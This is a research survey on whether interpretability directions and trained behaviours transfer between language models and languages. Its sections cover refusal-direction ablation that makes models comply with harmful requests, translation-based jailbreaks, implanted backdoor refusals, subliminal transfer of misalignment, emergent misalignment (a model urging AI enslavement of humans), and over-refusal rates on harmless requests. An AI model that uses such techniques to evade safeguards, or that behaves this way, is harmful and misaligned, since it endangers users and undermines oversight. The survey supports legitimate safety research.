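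Probes need a different rule from steering vectors because they calculate a score from the activations instead of changing them. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, transfer probes using the reverse map, from B to A, as *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) had done. Suppose A's probe adds A's two activations. In the reverse map, A's first activation is half of B's second, and A's second is minus B's first, so the probe's weights in B are (−1, ½). Using the steering direction (−1, 2) as the probe would give wrong answers. Inputs at (3, 0) and (0, 4) in A score 3 and 4 with A's probe, but would score 12 and 4 in B with the steering direction as weights.

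The most useful comparison for the result is a tool built directly on the target model. If that model refuses 4% of harmless requests normally, 84% when steered with its own refusal direction and 44% when steered with the direction carried over from another model, the carried direction recovers (44 − 4)/(84 − 4), or half, of the effect. A random direction of the same length shows how much effect any push of that size would have. A map fitted on mismatched inputs shows whether the pairing matters, and an untrained model shows how much of the effect comes from the network's design.

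Such controls can overturn a result. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) transferred directions for emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning, between four families of models. The transferred directions reduced one symptom by 13 to 46 percentage points, but random directions did about as well. Within a single model, the real directions changed 21 to 51 of 115 answers, while the controls changed at most two.

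A similar problem arises when the test is easy. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) cites a study by Agarwal in which steering vectors carried over from another model succeeded 71% of the time across 20 pairs of models, compared with 68% for the target model's own vectors. But the baseline was already 65.7%, which left little for either kind of vector to add.

Maps between models need to be tested on behaviour as well as fit. In *Dead Weights, Live Signals* (2026), a map from a small Llama model to a small Qwen model explained 30% of the variance in Qwen's activations, while a map fitted on shuffled pairs did worse than predicting the average, so the models clearly have something in common. But the paper also cites earlier work in which a map's fit had almost no correlation with how well it corrected the target model's behaviour.

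### Stitched networks and translated embeddings

The oldest version of this test is *model stitching*, which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced for image classifiers in 2015. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a simple trainable layer, then measure the accuracy of the combination. In 2021, Yamini Bansal and others found that networks of the same design could often be stitched with little loss of accuracy, even if they had been trained very differently.

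Stitching can also succeed when the networks represent different things. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Damian Smith, Harvey Mannering and Antonia Marcu (2025) stitched networks trained on other tasks, or even on clusters of random noise, into image classifiers. The stitching layer is trained on the labels of the final task, so if one network sorts its inputs into ten clean clusters, the layer can map each cluster to where the other network represents one of its ten classes, whatever the clusters originally meant. A map fitted only to match activations is less able to do this, which is why most of the recent studies use one.

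Luca Moschella and others proposed *relative representations*, which avoid fitting a map between models. They choose some reference inputs and describe every other input by the cosines of the angles between its vector and theirs. If two models differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, these descriptions are identical. The method wouldn't quite work for the invented models above, because B also stretches one axis, which changes the angles. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45° apart in A, but their counterparts in B are only 27° apart.

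All these methods need both models to process some of the same inputs, but in 2025 Rishi Jha and others showed that this isn't always necessary. Their system, vec2vec, learned to translate between different text models' *embeddings* (vectors that represent whole passages) without any matched pairs. The translated vectors had cosine similarities of up to 0.92 with the target model's own embeddings of the same passages. They called the idea behind the system the strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis, since it requires the two embedding spaces to be so similar in shape that they line up in only one way.

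*Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) extended this to images and text. Its co-authors include Phillip Isola, the senior author of the original Platonic hypothesis paper. The method sorts each set of embeddings into 30 clusters and looks for the pairing that best matches the similarities between clusters in one set to those in the other. It then rotates one set onto the other and repeatedly improves the match between individual items. The score is the share of candidates that end up closer than the true match, which is 0.5 by chance and 0 for a perfect translation.

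Across 21 pairs of vision and language models, the average score was 0.154, meaning that about 154 of every 1,000 captions were closer to a photograph than its own caption was. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, scores 0.0006 on the same test. The translation still classified small photographs into ten categories with 47% accuracy, without any labels or captioned examples. It also worked, though less well, when the photographs and captions came from different datasets, so its success did not depend solely on matching pairs hidden in the data.

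Between text models, the same method made almost no errors. In the same comparison, vec2vec averaged 0.41, not far from chance, so its best results seem to have been hard to reproduce reliably. I think the difference between text-to-text and image-to-text translation matters more than the difference between methods. It fits the evidence from similarity scores, in which different media share broad categories but not fine detail. Translation also worked best where a similarity score was already high, but calculating that score requires matched pairs, so someone with only unmatched data can't yet tell in advance whether the translation will be good.

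### Steering vectors and probes

The first studies of steering vectors mostly used small models from one family. Narmeen Oozeer and others (2025) transferred vectors for refusal, and for removing hidden triggers planted in a model, between models with up to 3 billion parameters. They mainly used a nonlinear map trained on data from the same tasks, and had mixed results with linear maps. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, transferred vectors between Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters using a linear map fitted on general text. A refusal vector transferred in either direction had about the same effect as the target model's own. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted a map using only the vectors that each Llama 3 model uses to score words at its output, without any activations. This map transferred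 steering vectors from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

These results could come from the similar designs, training data and tokens of models in the same family as much as from shared concepts. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) is the widest test across families. It covers 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which makes 110 ordered pairs of source and target models. The tools tested included a refusal direction and a "correctness" direction, which is the average difference between a model's representations of right and wrong answers. The correctness direction was used to choose among possible answers to new questions. The table gives the effect of the carried-over tool as a share of the effect of the target model's own tool. A negative figure means that choosing with the carried-over tool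 gave worse answers than the target model gave without any tool.

| What the researchers fitted the map on | Refusal | Correctness, science questions | Correctness, common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| The same, plus prompts like those the tool works on | 102% | 88% | 98% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% |
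| School mathematics only | 2% | −66% | 15% |
| (Random direction, no map) | 1% | −150% | −6% |

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the differences to *coverage*. Suppose the four questions in the earlier example had all varied along A's first axis. The map would then contain no information about the second axis, and the penalty on W would set that part to zero. The map would turn the refusal direction (1, 1) into (0, 2), losing the contribution of its second component. The coverage score is the length of the part of the direction that survives divided by the length of the whole, here 1/√2, or about 0.71. Computing it requires no labels from the target. For refusal, maps with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, while those below 0.8 recovered 4%. Ordinary questions scored 0.88.

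Coverage depends on the form of the prompts as well as their topic. The map was fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions, including 600 from the science test, but none of them came with answers, and the correctness direction compares questions followed by answers. Coverage also explains earlier reports that maps fail outside the subject they were fitted on.

The 102% is weaker evidence of a shared concept than it looks. Armstrong and colleagues needed only 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to reach it. Once a map matches one model's harmful and harmless prompts to the other's, it must also match the difference between the two groups' averages. That would happen with almost any two models that separate the groups, even if one sorted requests by harm and the other by whether they sound illicit, as long as both sorted these prompts the same way. The researchers note that the same 32 prompts are enough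 to build a refusal direction in the target model from scratch, but they take the transfer as evidence that the mechanism corresponds across the two models. I think the 54% from ordinary questions is a better measure of what the models already had in common.

The result for correctness is stronger. The added prompts included right and wrong answers without marking which was which, so the map had to preserve a finer distinction than the one between two obvious groups. The most prominent direction in the target's own activations, found without labels, was useless for choosing answers to the science questions. The carried direction worked about as well as one learned from 25 labelled questions.

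### Reading a concept and acting on it

Sadeghi and Becker compared how well probes and steering vectors transfer between three models from different families, with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They fitted the maps between models on neutral sentences from Wikipedia. Transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Transferred steering vectors kept 44–93% of the effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. The gap was larger for a third concept, whether the model is unable to answer a question, where probes kept 89–96% and steering vectors kept 30–79%.

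Some of this gap comes from the scoring, because the target's own probes were nearly perfect and a slightly worse probe still looks good on that scale. On a scale without this ceiling, probes kept 65–79% and still beat steering in nine of the 12 comparisons. The maps also fitted the test texts less well than the neutral sentences. Nine comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. So probes seem to carry over between models better than steering vectors do, but this is a tendency in three models, not yet a firm result.

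Even within a single model, the best probe for truthfulness, used as a steering vector, had only 21–64% of the effect of the simple difference between averages. A team that borrows a successful probe from another model therefore can't assume it will be useful for steering.

Usama and Chang tested a probe for whether a model would answer a problem correctly. On other models, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5–5.5% of answers, so the little information that carried over seems to have had almost no role in producing them.

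Murphy and Brostow tested more directly whether the effects of a push carry over between models. They took the directions that promote particular words in two models, fitted a single rotation between them using 6,000 words, and then used it to carry over the directions for 300 other words. If the two models organise their outputs in the same way, a push towards "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor" in both. Across 56 pairs of language models from different families, the carried direction's side effects on other words had a correlation of 0.78 with those of the target model's own direction in the middle layers, and 0.72 in late layers. A map that could also stretch and shear did only slightly better (0.85 and 0.78), and a rotation fitted on shuffled words did not work.

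They also carried directions from language models to image classifiers that had never received any text. This multiplied the odds of the intended class by about 20, but on a logarithmic scale that is only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction. About two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related classes, so the directions mostly favoured the general category rather than the specific class. Vision models trained without labels or text shared none of this structure with language models. The agreement on outputs may therefore depend on training both models to name things in human terms, which would fit Ramidi and Scharp's argument that people are the common cause.

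### Size and family

Armstrong and colleagues found that model family made no difference once the map covered the right prompts. Recovery of refusal steering was 102% both within and across families. Steering a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from a 1-billion-parameter one produced 101% of the native effect, and steering in the other direction produced 96%. But nearly every pair scored about 100%, so the test can't show whether larger models share more.

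Other studies do find that model family matters. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) transferred refusal steering from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The steering succeeded on 84–89% of test requests in two larger Llama models, but on only 20–29% in two Qwen models. No rival method exceeded 52% on either Qwen model. The studies use different maps, prompts and measures of success, so it isn't clear whether better coverage would have closed the gap.

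There is little sign that transfer improves steadily with model size. Armstrong and colleagues report that Agarwal found steering carried over less well to models below about 1.7 billion parameters, but in their own tests the two smallest target models recovered 97% and 102%. Murphy and Brostow used directions from language models to change which object vision-language models reported seeing. This worked on 84% of tests with a 2-billion-parameter model and on 77% with both the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models. If transfer depends on how far models have converged, these figures fit the plateau in Murphy and Brostow's similarity scores better than they fit continued convergence.

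Directions may not carry over even between models fine-tuned from the same starting model. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) took a direction for misalignment from one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, fine-tuned on insecure code, and removed it from another copy, fine-tuned on bad medical advice. This increased misbehaviour, whereas removing the medical model's own direction reduced it.

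### One dictionary for several models

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained a single sparse autoencoder for four language models from different families, each with about a billion parameters, instead of moving one direction at a time. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given dictionary entry, such as number 500, is meant to be the same feature in all four. For about half of the training, the autoencoder uses all four models together to select which entries to activate for a piece of text. For the other half, it uses one randomly picked model to select the entries for all four, so that the dictionary also works for a single model.

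The shared dictionary explained 0.803 of the variance, which is 96.6% of the 0.831 that separate dictionaries explained. Training rewards shared entries, so this result alone doesn't show that the models already had the same features. Ognev and colleagues therefore froze the dictionary and attached models that hadn't been used to build it. When they left out each of the four original models in turn and attached it later, it reached about 98% of the quality it had with its own separate dictionary. A newer model with a substantially different design reached 97%.

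Descriptions of features often carried over too. One description fitted all four models for 88 of 90 selected features. But the selection was favourable, since automatic labelling gave a clear description in only about a tenth of cases overall. The features' effects were less similar across models. The correlation between models was 0.48 for how strongly a feature affects the output, while a monitoring tool would ideally rely on features with near-identical roles. Ognev and colleagues conclude that each model still uses the shared features partly in its own way. They have not tested larger models.

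### Attacks and patterns that people don't perceive

An attack that makes one model fail often works on others, which is also evidence about what models share. In 2023, Andy Zou and others reported that attacks developed on small open models succeeded on 66% of test requests to Google's PaLM 2 but only about 2% of those to Anthropic's Claude 2. So some models may share a weakness that others lack.

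Rico Angell and others (2025) tested 33 attacks on 20 open models and found that attacks carried over more often between models that represented *harmless* prompts similarly. To check whether this was more than a correlation, they trained one model to imitate another on harmless prompts only. This made the two models more similar, and attacks then carried over between them more often. So similarity in how models represent harmless prompts can affect whether they refuse harmful ones.

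But models can share patterns that people don't recognise. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Andrew Ilyas and others (2019) made changes to training photographs that were too small for people to see but caused a network to classify each photograph as a randomly chosen class. They labelled each photograph with that class, so to a person most of the labels looked wrong. A new network trained only on these photographs still classified 63% of ordinary photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The invisible patterns must therefore have been real clues to what ordinary photographs show, and both networks could use them.

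Ilyas and others also found that attacks carried over most easily to the model designs that learned best from such patterns. This is among the clearest evidence that models can agree with each other without agreeing with people. Two models might share a direction for "harmful" that is accurate partly because it tracks regularities no person has noticed. The direction would work perfectly when carried from one model to the other, and that success would not reveal how it differs from people's concept of "harmful".

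However, attacks do not always carry over. Rylan Schaeffer and others (2024) tested altered images on more than 40 vision-language models. The images reliably worked on the models they were made for but hardly ever on others, even when two models shared a vision component or language model. They partly transferred only between nearly identical models, such as two stages of the same training run. This makes attacks that do transfer weaker evidence for shared concepts, but it isn't strong evidence against them, because an attack may exploit a quirk of the original model even if models have most of their concepts in common.

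### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A trait can pass from one model to another through data that is unrelated in meaning to the trait. Alex Cloud and others (2025) gave a "teacher" model a liking for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, and it went from naming the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time to over 60%. They called this *subliminal learning*. Misaligned behaviour also passed to the student, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations. The transfer mostly failed when the teacher and student came from different base models.

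The reason is easiest to see when the teacher has changed only slightly. Suppose that both models start with parameters θ, and fine-tuning moves the teacher to θ + Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the output responds to each parameter. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

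Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. So imitating the teacher on any input at all, including lists of numbers, never moves the student away from the teacher's change and generally moves it closer. If the student starts from different parameters, the same numbers in Δ no longer mean the same thing, and the argument breaks down.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) found that a student model can pick up misalignment from its teacher even if the student writes all the training text and the teacher only scores how likely each word is. The effect was stronger than when the student copied the teacher's text. Changing the text affected how much misalignment the student acquired, and the teacher determined which kinds of task it showed up in most. Every student started from the same model as its teacher, so the experiments don't show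 how well this method would work between unrelated models.

Subliminal learning shows that transfer between models isn't always evidence of a shared concept. The numbers carry the owl preference because the two models have the same parameters, not because either has a concept that links numbers to owls. Subliminal learning usually fails between different base models, so one model may not pick up another's traits from a list of numbers even when a simple map can carry a refusal direction between them.

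## Does behaviour trained in one language carry over to others?

Subliminal learning can pass a behaviour between models through lists of numbers, so transfer doesn't always depend on meaning. Translation is a cleaner test because it replaces nearly every word of a request but keeps most of the meaning. In the earlier refusal example, a model that learned to refuse based on English words should stop refusing when the request is in Swahili. It should still refuse if it learned to respond to harm, or to whether a request sounds illicit.

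A failure to carry over is harder to interpret, because a model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may not have recognised the harm in that language, or may have recognised it without connecting it to refusal. The hopeful argument about scale depends on larger models doing better at both, and only a few studies have compared models of different sizes.

### An implanted behaviour that spread further in larger models

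He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TUBA*, tested how far a behaviour spreads when someone slips it into the training data for only one or two languages. They fine-tuned BLOOM models on ordinary instructions in 12 languages, with 5,000 examples per language. They altered a fifth of the Spanish and Indonesian examples to teach the model to refuse reasonable requests under a condition they had chosen, giving a plausible excuse in the language of the request. They did not alter the examples in the other ten languages.

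The behaviour became more common as the models grew from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. The largest model showed it in 57% of test cases, averaged over the 12 languages, almost twice the rate of the smallest. This average includes Spanish and Indonesian, where the largest model's rate was 99–100%. If the smallest model learned the behaviour equally well in those two languages, its rate in the other ten was about 15%, compared with 49% for the largest. If it learned the behaviour less well, part of the increase comes from better learning of the training examples rather than wider generalisation.

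The BLOOM models share a design and a pretraining corpus, so this is fairly good evidence that size itself helps. But the amount of data in each language seems to have mattered more. In the largest model, the behaviour appeared in 85% of cases in English, French, Portuguese, Vietnamese and Chinese, but in only 13% of cases in German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai. He et al. attribute the difference to BLOOM's pretraining data, which left out the second group of languages.

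Comparisons between model families are less clear. He and colleagues conclude that more powerful models are more susceptible. When the behaviour was implanted only in Chinese, the average rate was 89% in GPT-3.5-turbo and 99.7% in GPT-4o. But Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) was well below Gemma (7 billion) on most of their tests, although it beats Gemma on several public benchmarks. Some of the gap came from scoring, because two of the tests counted only English replies and Llama 3 tended to reply in the language of the request. Llama 3 was still behind after the researchers allowed for this.

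### Training Llama models to refuse

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, compared two sizes of Llama 3.1 on refusal, a behaviour that developers want. They started with versions that other people had altered to remove the tendency to refuse. They then used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Here the better answer was always a refusal. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to a harmful request. The "low-resource" languages, which have less text available for training, were Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

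| Training data | 8 billion, high-resource | 8 billion, low-resource | 70 billion, high-resource | 70 billion, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Training in English largely carried over to other languages in both models, but the larger one failed more often. In Slovenian, the 70-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 20% of the time and the smaller model 2%. When the training covered all 12 languages, the larger model did better.

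After English-only training, the smaller model often stopped replying in the user's language, with drops of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, while the larger model almost always used the right language. The smaller model may have learned something closer to "refuse, in English" than to "refuse harm", so it would be a mistake to conclude that larger models generalise refusal less well. Every training request was harmful, so a rule of refusing everything would also have fitted the data, and the safety test contained no harmless requests that would have exposed such a rule.

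The two starting models also came from separate projects, and the 12-language dataset had 12 times as many examples as the English one. Both models had learned to refuse in many languages before anyone removed the behaviour, so the new training may have partly restored old connections.

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the smaller model on one language at a time, with the same number of examples in each. Training in English reduced harmful answers in Latvian from 54% to 6%, but training in Latvian reduced harmful answers in English only from 75% to 35%. Model size can't explain this asymmetry, since both results come from the same model. Training carried over almost perfectly between Portuguese and Spanish, which are closely related, and training in either one left about 2% harmful answers in the other.

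### The same comparison in up to 60 languages

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, compared more languages but did not start with models that lacked refusal behaviour. They translated 200 harmful requests into up to 60 languages and another 500 into up to 44. Their tests included two Apertus models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

On both sets, translating the requests from English increased the rate of harmful answers more in the larger Apertus model than in the smaller one. On the first set, the smaller model gave harmful answers to 8.5% of the original English requests and 10.1% of the translated ones, while the larger model's rates were 8.5% and 13.0%. On the second set, the rate rose from 4.3% to 10.5% in the smaller model and from 3.2% to 14.2% in the larger. The results were more mixed when the researchers replaced details in the requests with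 local groups, events or institutions. The larger model gave harmful answers about half as often as the smaller one on the first set (6.0% against 12.2%) and about equally often on the second.

How developers train a model can matter more than its size. A later Apertus model, also with 8 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to only 1.9% of the translated requests in the first set, but it refused 25% of the harmless requests written to resemble them, up from 10% in the earlier version. Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 20 billion gave harmful answers less than 1% of the time on both sets, but GPT-OSS refused 32–45% of the harmless requests. These refusal rates probably exaggerate how often the models refuse harmless requests, because human raters agreed with the "harmless" label only 65% of the time.

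Neuwinger and colleagues then trained several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on harmful and harmless requests in 44 languages. In the original Apertus model, harmful answers to the harmful requests fell from 10.3% to 1.4%, and refusals of harmless requests also fell. The models improved almost as much in languages outside the training set. This is what one would expect if varied training data keeps models from learning narrow rules about particular languages, but the experiment doesn't show whether larger models need less variety.

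### Preference training and reward models

Behaviours other than refusal can carry over to other languages. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) used English examples to train models to prefer less toxic text, then measured toxicity in 17 languages. Toxicity fell more in languages where the model was better at *bilingual sentence retrieval*, which means picking out a sentence's translation by comparing internal representations. It fell most in Romance and Germanic languages, and generally less in languages with other scripts. The pattern held in BLOOM models with 1.7 and 7.1 billion parameters, among others.

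This suggests that English training carries over most to languages whose representations in the model already match those of English, which is useful evidence for the link between shared concepts and shared behaviour. However, it is only a correlation, and languages close to English also tend to have more training data, which could improve both retrieval and transfer.

Many developers use a *reward model*, a separate network that scores answers, and train the language model to get high scores. If the reward model has learned to score harm only in English, the language model may get little useful feedback in other languages. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) cites a study by Deng and others in which training from human feedback reduced harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues,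 2026) reviews 50 studies and describes a method designed to narrow this gap by training a model to favour safe answers over unsafe ones by a similar margin in every language. The method did better than standard preference training on several tests. Such methods train for consistency across languages, so their success doesn't show that training in English alone would have been enough.

### How researchers compute a refusal direction

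To see what carries over inside a model, researchers often use the refusal direction, here the difference between two averages of the model's activations just before it begins to reply:

r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

They compute this at many layers and keep the direction whose removal most reduces refusals. To remove it, they subtract the part of each activation vector x that lies along r:

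x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Suppose a model has only two activations, which average (5, 2) on harmful requests and (2, 6) on harmless ones. Then r is (3, −4), and r̂ is (0.6, −0.8). For a new request with activations (6, 2), the strength along the direction is 0.6 × 6 − 0.8 × 2 = 2. Removing it leaves (4.8, 3.6), which has zero strength along the direction.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, did this in 14 languages with models from four families. Removing a direction computed from English requests made the models comply with far more harmful requests in every language. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well. Removing any of these three raised compliance to around 90% or more in the languages where a model normally refused reliably. Adding a direction usually brought compliance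 close to zero.

*Turning the Spell Around* (2025) reports a similar result for permanent changes to a model. A safety vector from English prompts made models refuse harmful requests more often in Arabic, and one from Arabic prompts did the same in English, although the strength of the effect varied between models.

These experiments are strong evidence that a model uses much the same mechanism to refuse in different languages, but weaker evidence that it recognises harm equally well in each. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters complied with 2% of harmful requests in English, 29% in Korean and 83% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests formed clearer groups in English than in other languages, and that the harmful requests models complied with lay between the groups. But their measure of separation was only a rough guide to compliance. In Llama, it was higher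 for Yoruba than for German, even though the model complied with only 4% of harmful requests in German.

Wang and colleagues cite other work suggesting that models encode harmfulness and refusal differently, and they treat recognising harm as a step before refusing. The refusal direction could therefore be universal even if what triggers it varies widely. They tested models of several sizes to check that the result was general, but did not look for a trend with size. Compliance was often above 90% after they removed the direction, so a trend would have been hard to see.

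### Languages in which a model rarely refuses

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the method with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests in each language after Ivanova removed a direction computed from one of the languages.

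| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 25% | 88% | 92% |
| English | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Belarusian | 93% | 96% | 90% | 97% |
| Bashkir | 6% | 44% | 72% | 85% |
| Tajik | 33% | 72% | 89% | 92% |

The English and Belarusian directions worked widely across languages. Removing the Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English and made the model comply less often in Bashkir. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%. Ivanova's conclusion that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably affect refusal in any language is therefore too strong for Tajik.

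The method may partly explain the one-sidedness. The model answers nearly all requests in Bashkir, harmful or not, so the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless requests may reflect topic or wording rather than refusal. A weak Bashkir direction therefore shows that the model seldom connects Bashkir requests to refusal, but not that it has a different concept of harm in Bashkir.

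Adding the English direction was more informative, as it reduced compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse in these languages, but the requests alone usually don't make it do so. Ivanova also found that the Bashkir direction most resembled the English one at later layers than the one used for the intervention, and the Tajik direction at earlier layers, so intervening at the wrong layer may explain some of the missing transfer. The study covers only one model, and Ivanova checked the machine translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi, without native knowledge of the three languages studied.

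### Understanding a request without refusing it

Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yong and others in which translating harmful requests into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with under 15% for high-resource languages. A model that gives a useful answer to a harmful request must have understood most of the request, since a total failure to understand would more likely produce a confused answer.

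The evidence for the same gap in a later commercial model is weaker. Faruna reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35–55% in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala. The test used only 14 requests per language, and the English ones were blunt while many of the others had a fictional or historical framing. The scoring also relied mainly on English refusal phrases, so it could miss a refusal in Hausa.

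Understanding a request is not the same as representing it as harmful. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for the second inside models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They computed the English refusal direction r_en and the corresponding difference between harmful and harmless requests, r_L, in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They then calculated how much of the English signal each language retained:

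retained share = (r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en)

The result is 100% if the two differences are the same and zero if they are at right angles. It was below 10% in nearly every case, and sometimes negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%, although the figure for Swahili in Mistral was −7%.

Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models encode the concepts but do not connect them to their safety mechanisms. They cite cosine similarities of 0.95–0.996 between literal translations and versions that native speakers rewrote for local readers. Both sets of requests are in the same language, so the result suggests that local wording barely changes how a model represents a harmful request in Hausa, but it does not show that the model represents the request as it would in English. The method also produces part of the similarity, because the researchers subtracted the same average for harmless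 requests from both sets.

In a more direct test, they trained probes to separate safe from unsafe requests in English, then applied them to the four African languages. In Hausa and Twi, the probes often failed to identify harmful requests as unsafe, so the concept of harm may not have carried over. In Amharic, the probes did better in some layers of Qwen2.5 and Mistral, even though those models retained only about −1% and 2% of the English refusal signal. The concept therefore seems to have carried over to Amharic without the trained behaviour. This evidence is still indirect, because a probe can find information that a model doesn't use, and Oppong and colleagues did not test whether the models refused.

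In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied the gap by finding what successful refusals depend on. In one of their examples, a model answers a general-knowledge question correctly in one language but complies with a harmful request in the same language. They searched for neurons that contribute to refusals but not to ordinary answers, and traced links between these neurons in neighbouring layers. Some of the links in each non-English language also appeared in English.

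Disabling these shared links made models much less safe in other languages. On one set of requests, the rate of harmful answers rose from 31% to 53% in Llama 3.1 and from 33% to 92% in Qwen3, both with 8 billion parameters. Disabling the same number of random links changed the rates by less than one percentage point. Before any links were disabled, models were also safer in languages that shared more links with English. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because disabling all the safety links in Qwen3, including the shared ones, had a smaller effect than disabling only the shared ones.

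Together with Ivanova's result, this suggests that refusal in a low-resource language often depends on a mechanism that the model also uses in English, but that many harmful requests in that language don't activate it. For the four-step argument, this means that a model could have a language-independent concept of harm and still fail to refuse in some languages. Training also has to connect the concept to refusal strongly enough that harmful requests in every language trigger it.

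### How to isolate the effect of size

The training method alone can make a large difference. Miao and colleagues trained the same Llama model in several ways and measured its average rate of harmful answers across English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili. The rate was 24% before this training, 11% after the model learned to imitate safe answers, and 7% after DPO. The amount of data per language is another confounder, because newer, larger models usually train on more text in every language. Lemofouet and colleagues list uneven pretraining data and a shortage of preference data from native speakers among the main causes of poor transfer.

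To isolate the effect of size, researchers would start with several models of the same design but different sizes, pretrained on the same multilingual text. They would fine-tune one copy of each on the same English examples, including harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and check that every size had learned the behaviour equally well in English. They would fine-tune a second copy on the same examples split across all the languages, to measure how well a model of that size can learn the behaviour in each. They would then calculate transfer as the improvement from English training divided by the improvement from multilingual training.

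In Krasnodębska and colleagues' results for low-resource languages, that share is 105% for the smaller Llama model and 88% for the larger one. The smaller model scores above 100% because multilingual training worked less well for it than English training did, so the test needs well-matched data and a check on the language of the replies. If size itself helps training attach to meaning, the share should rise with size even among languages with equal amounts of pretraining text. If larger models do better only because they were trained on more Swahili text, the rise should disappear when models of every size are trained on the same amount. The BLOOM experiment by He and colleagues comes closest to this design, and its results favour the size explanation, but its largest model has only 7.1 billion parameters.

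## How broad a concept does fine-tuning pick out?

When a model trained to refuse certain requests in English also refuses them in Tajik, the training has generalised as its developers wanted. Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the training examples. A model trained to write unsafe code may have learned a lesson about code, careless work or malice, and the examples are consistent with all three. Step 3 of the four-step argument implies that larger models will tend to learn the broader lessons.

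### Bad code and bad advice

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers. Each answer contained only code with a security flaw, and no comment pointed out the flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. It also wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and suggested a hitman to a user who had had enough of their husband. On eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is an extreme case of a model learning a lesson that is too abstract rather than too literal.

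Three control experiments did not produce the same effect. In one, the answers contained secure code. In another, a model trained to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly malicious. In the third, the insecure code was the same, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues conclude that what a model learns depends on what the assistant seems to intend, not just on what it writes.

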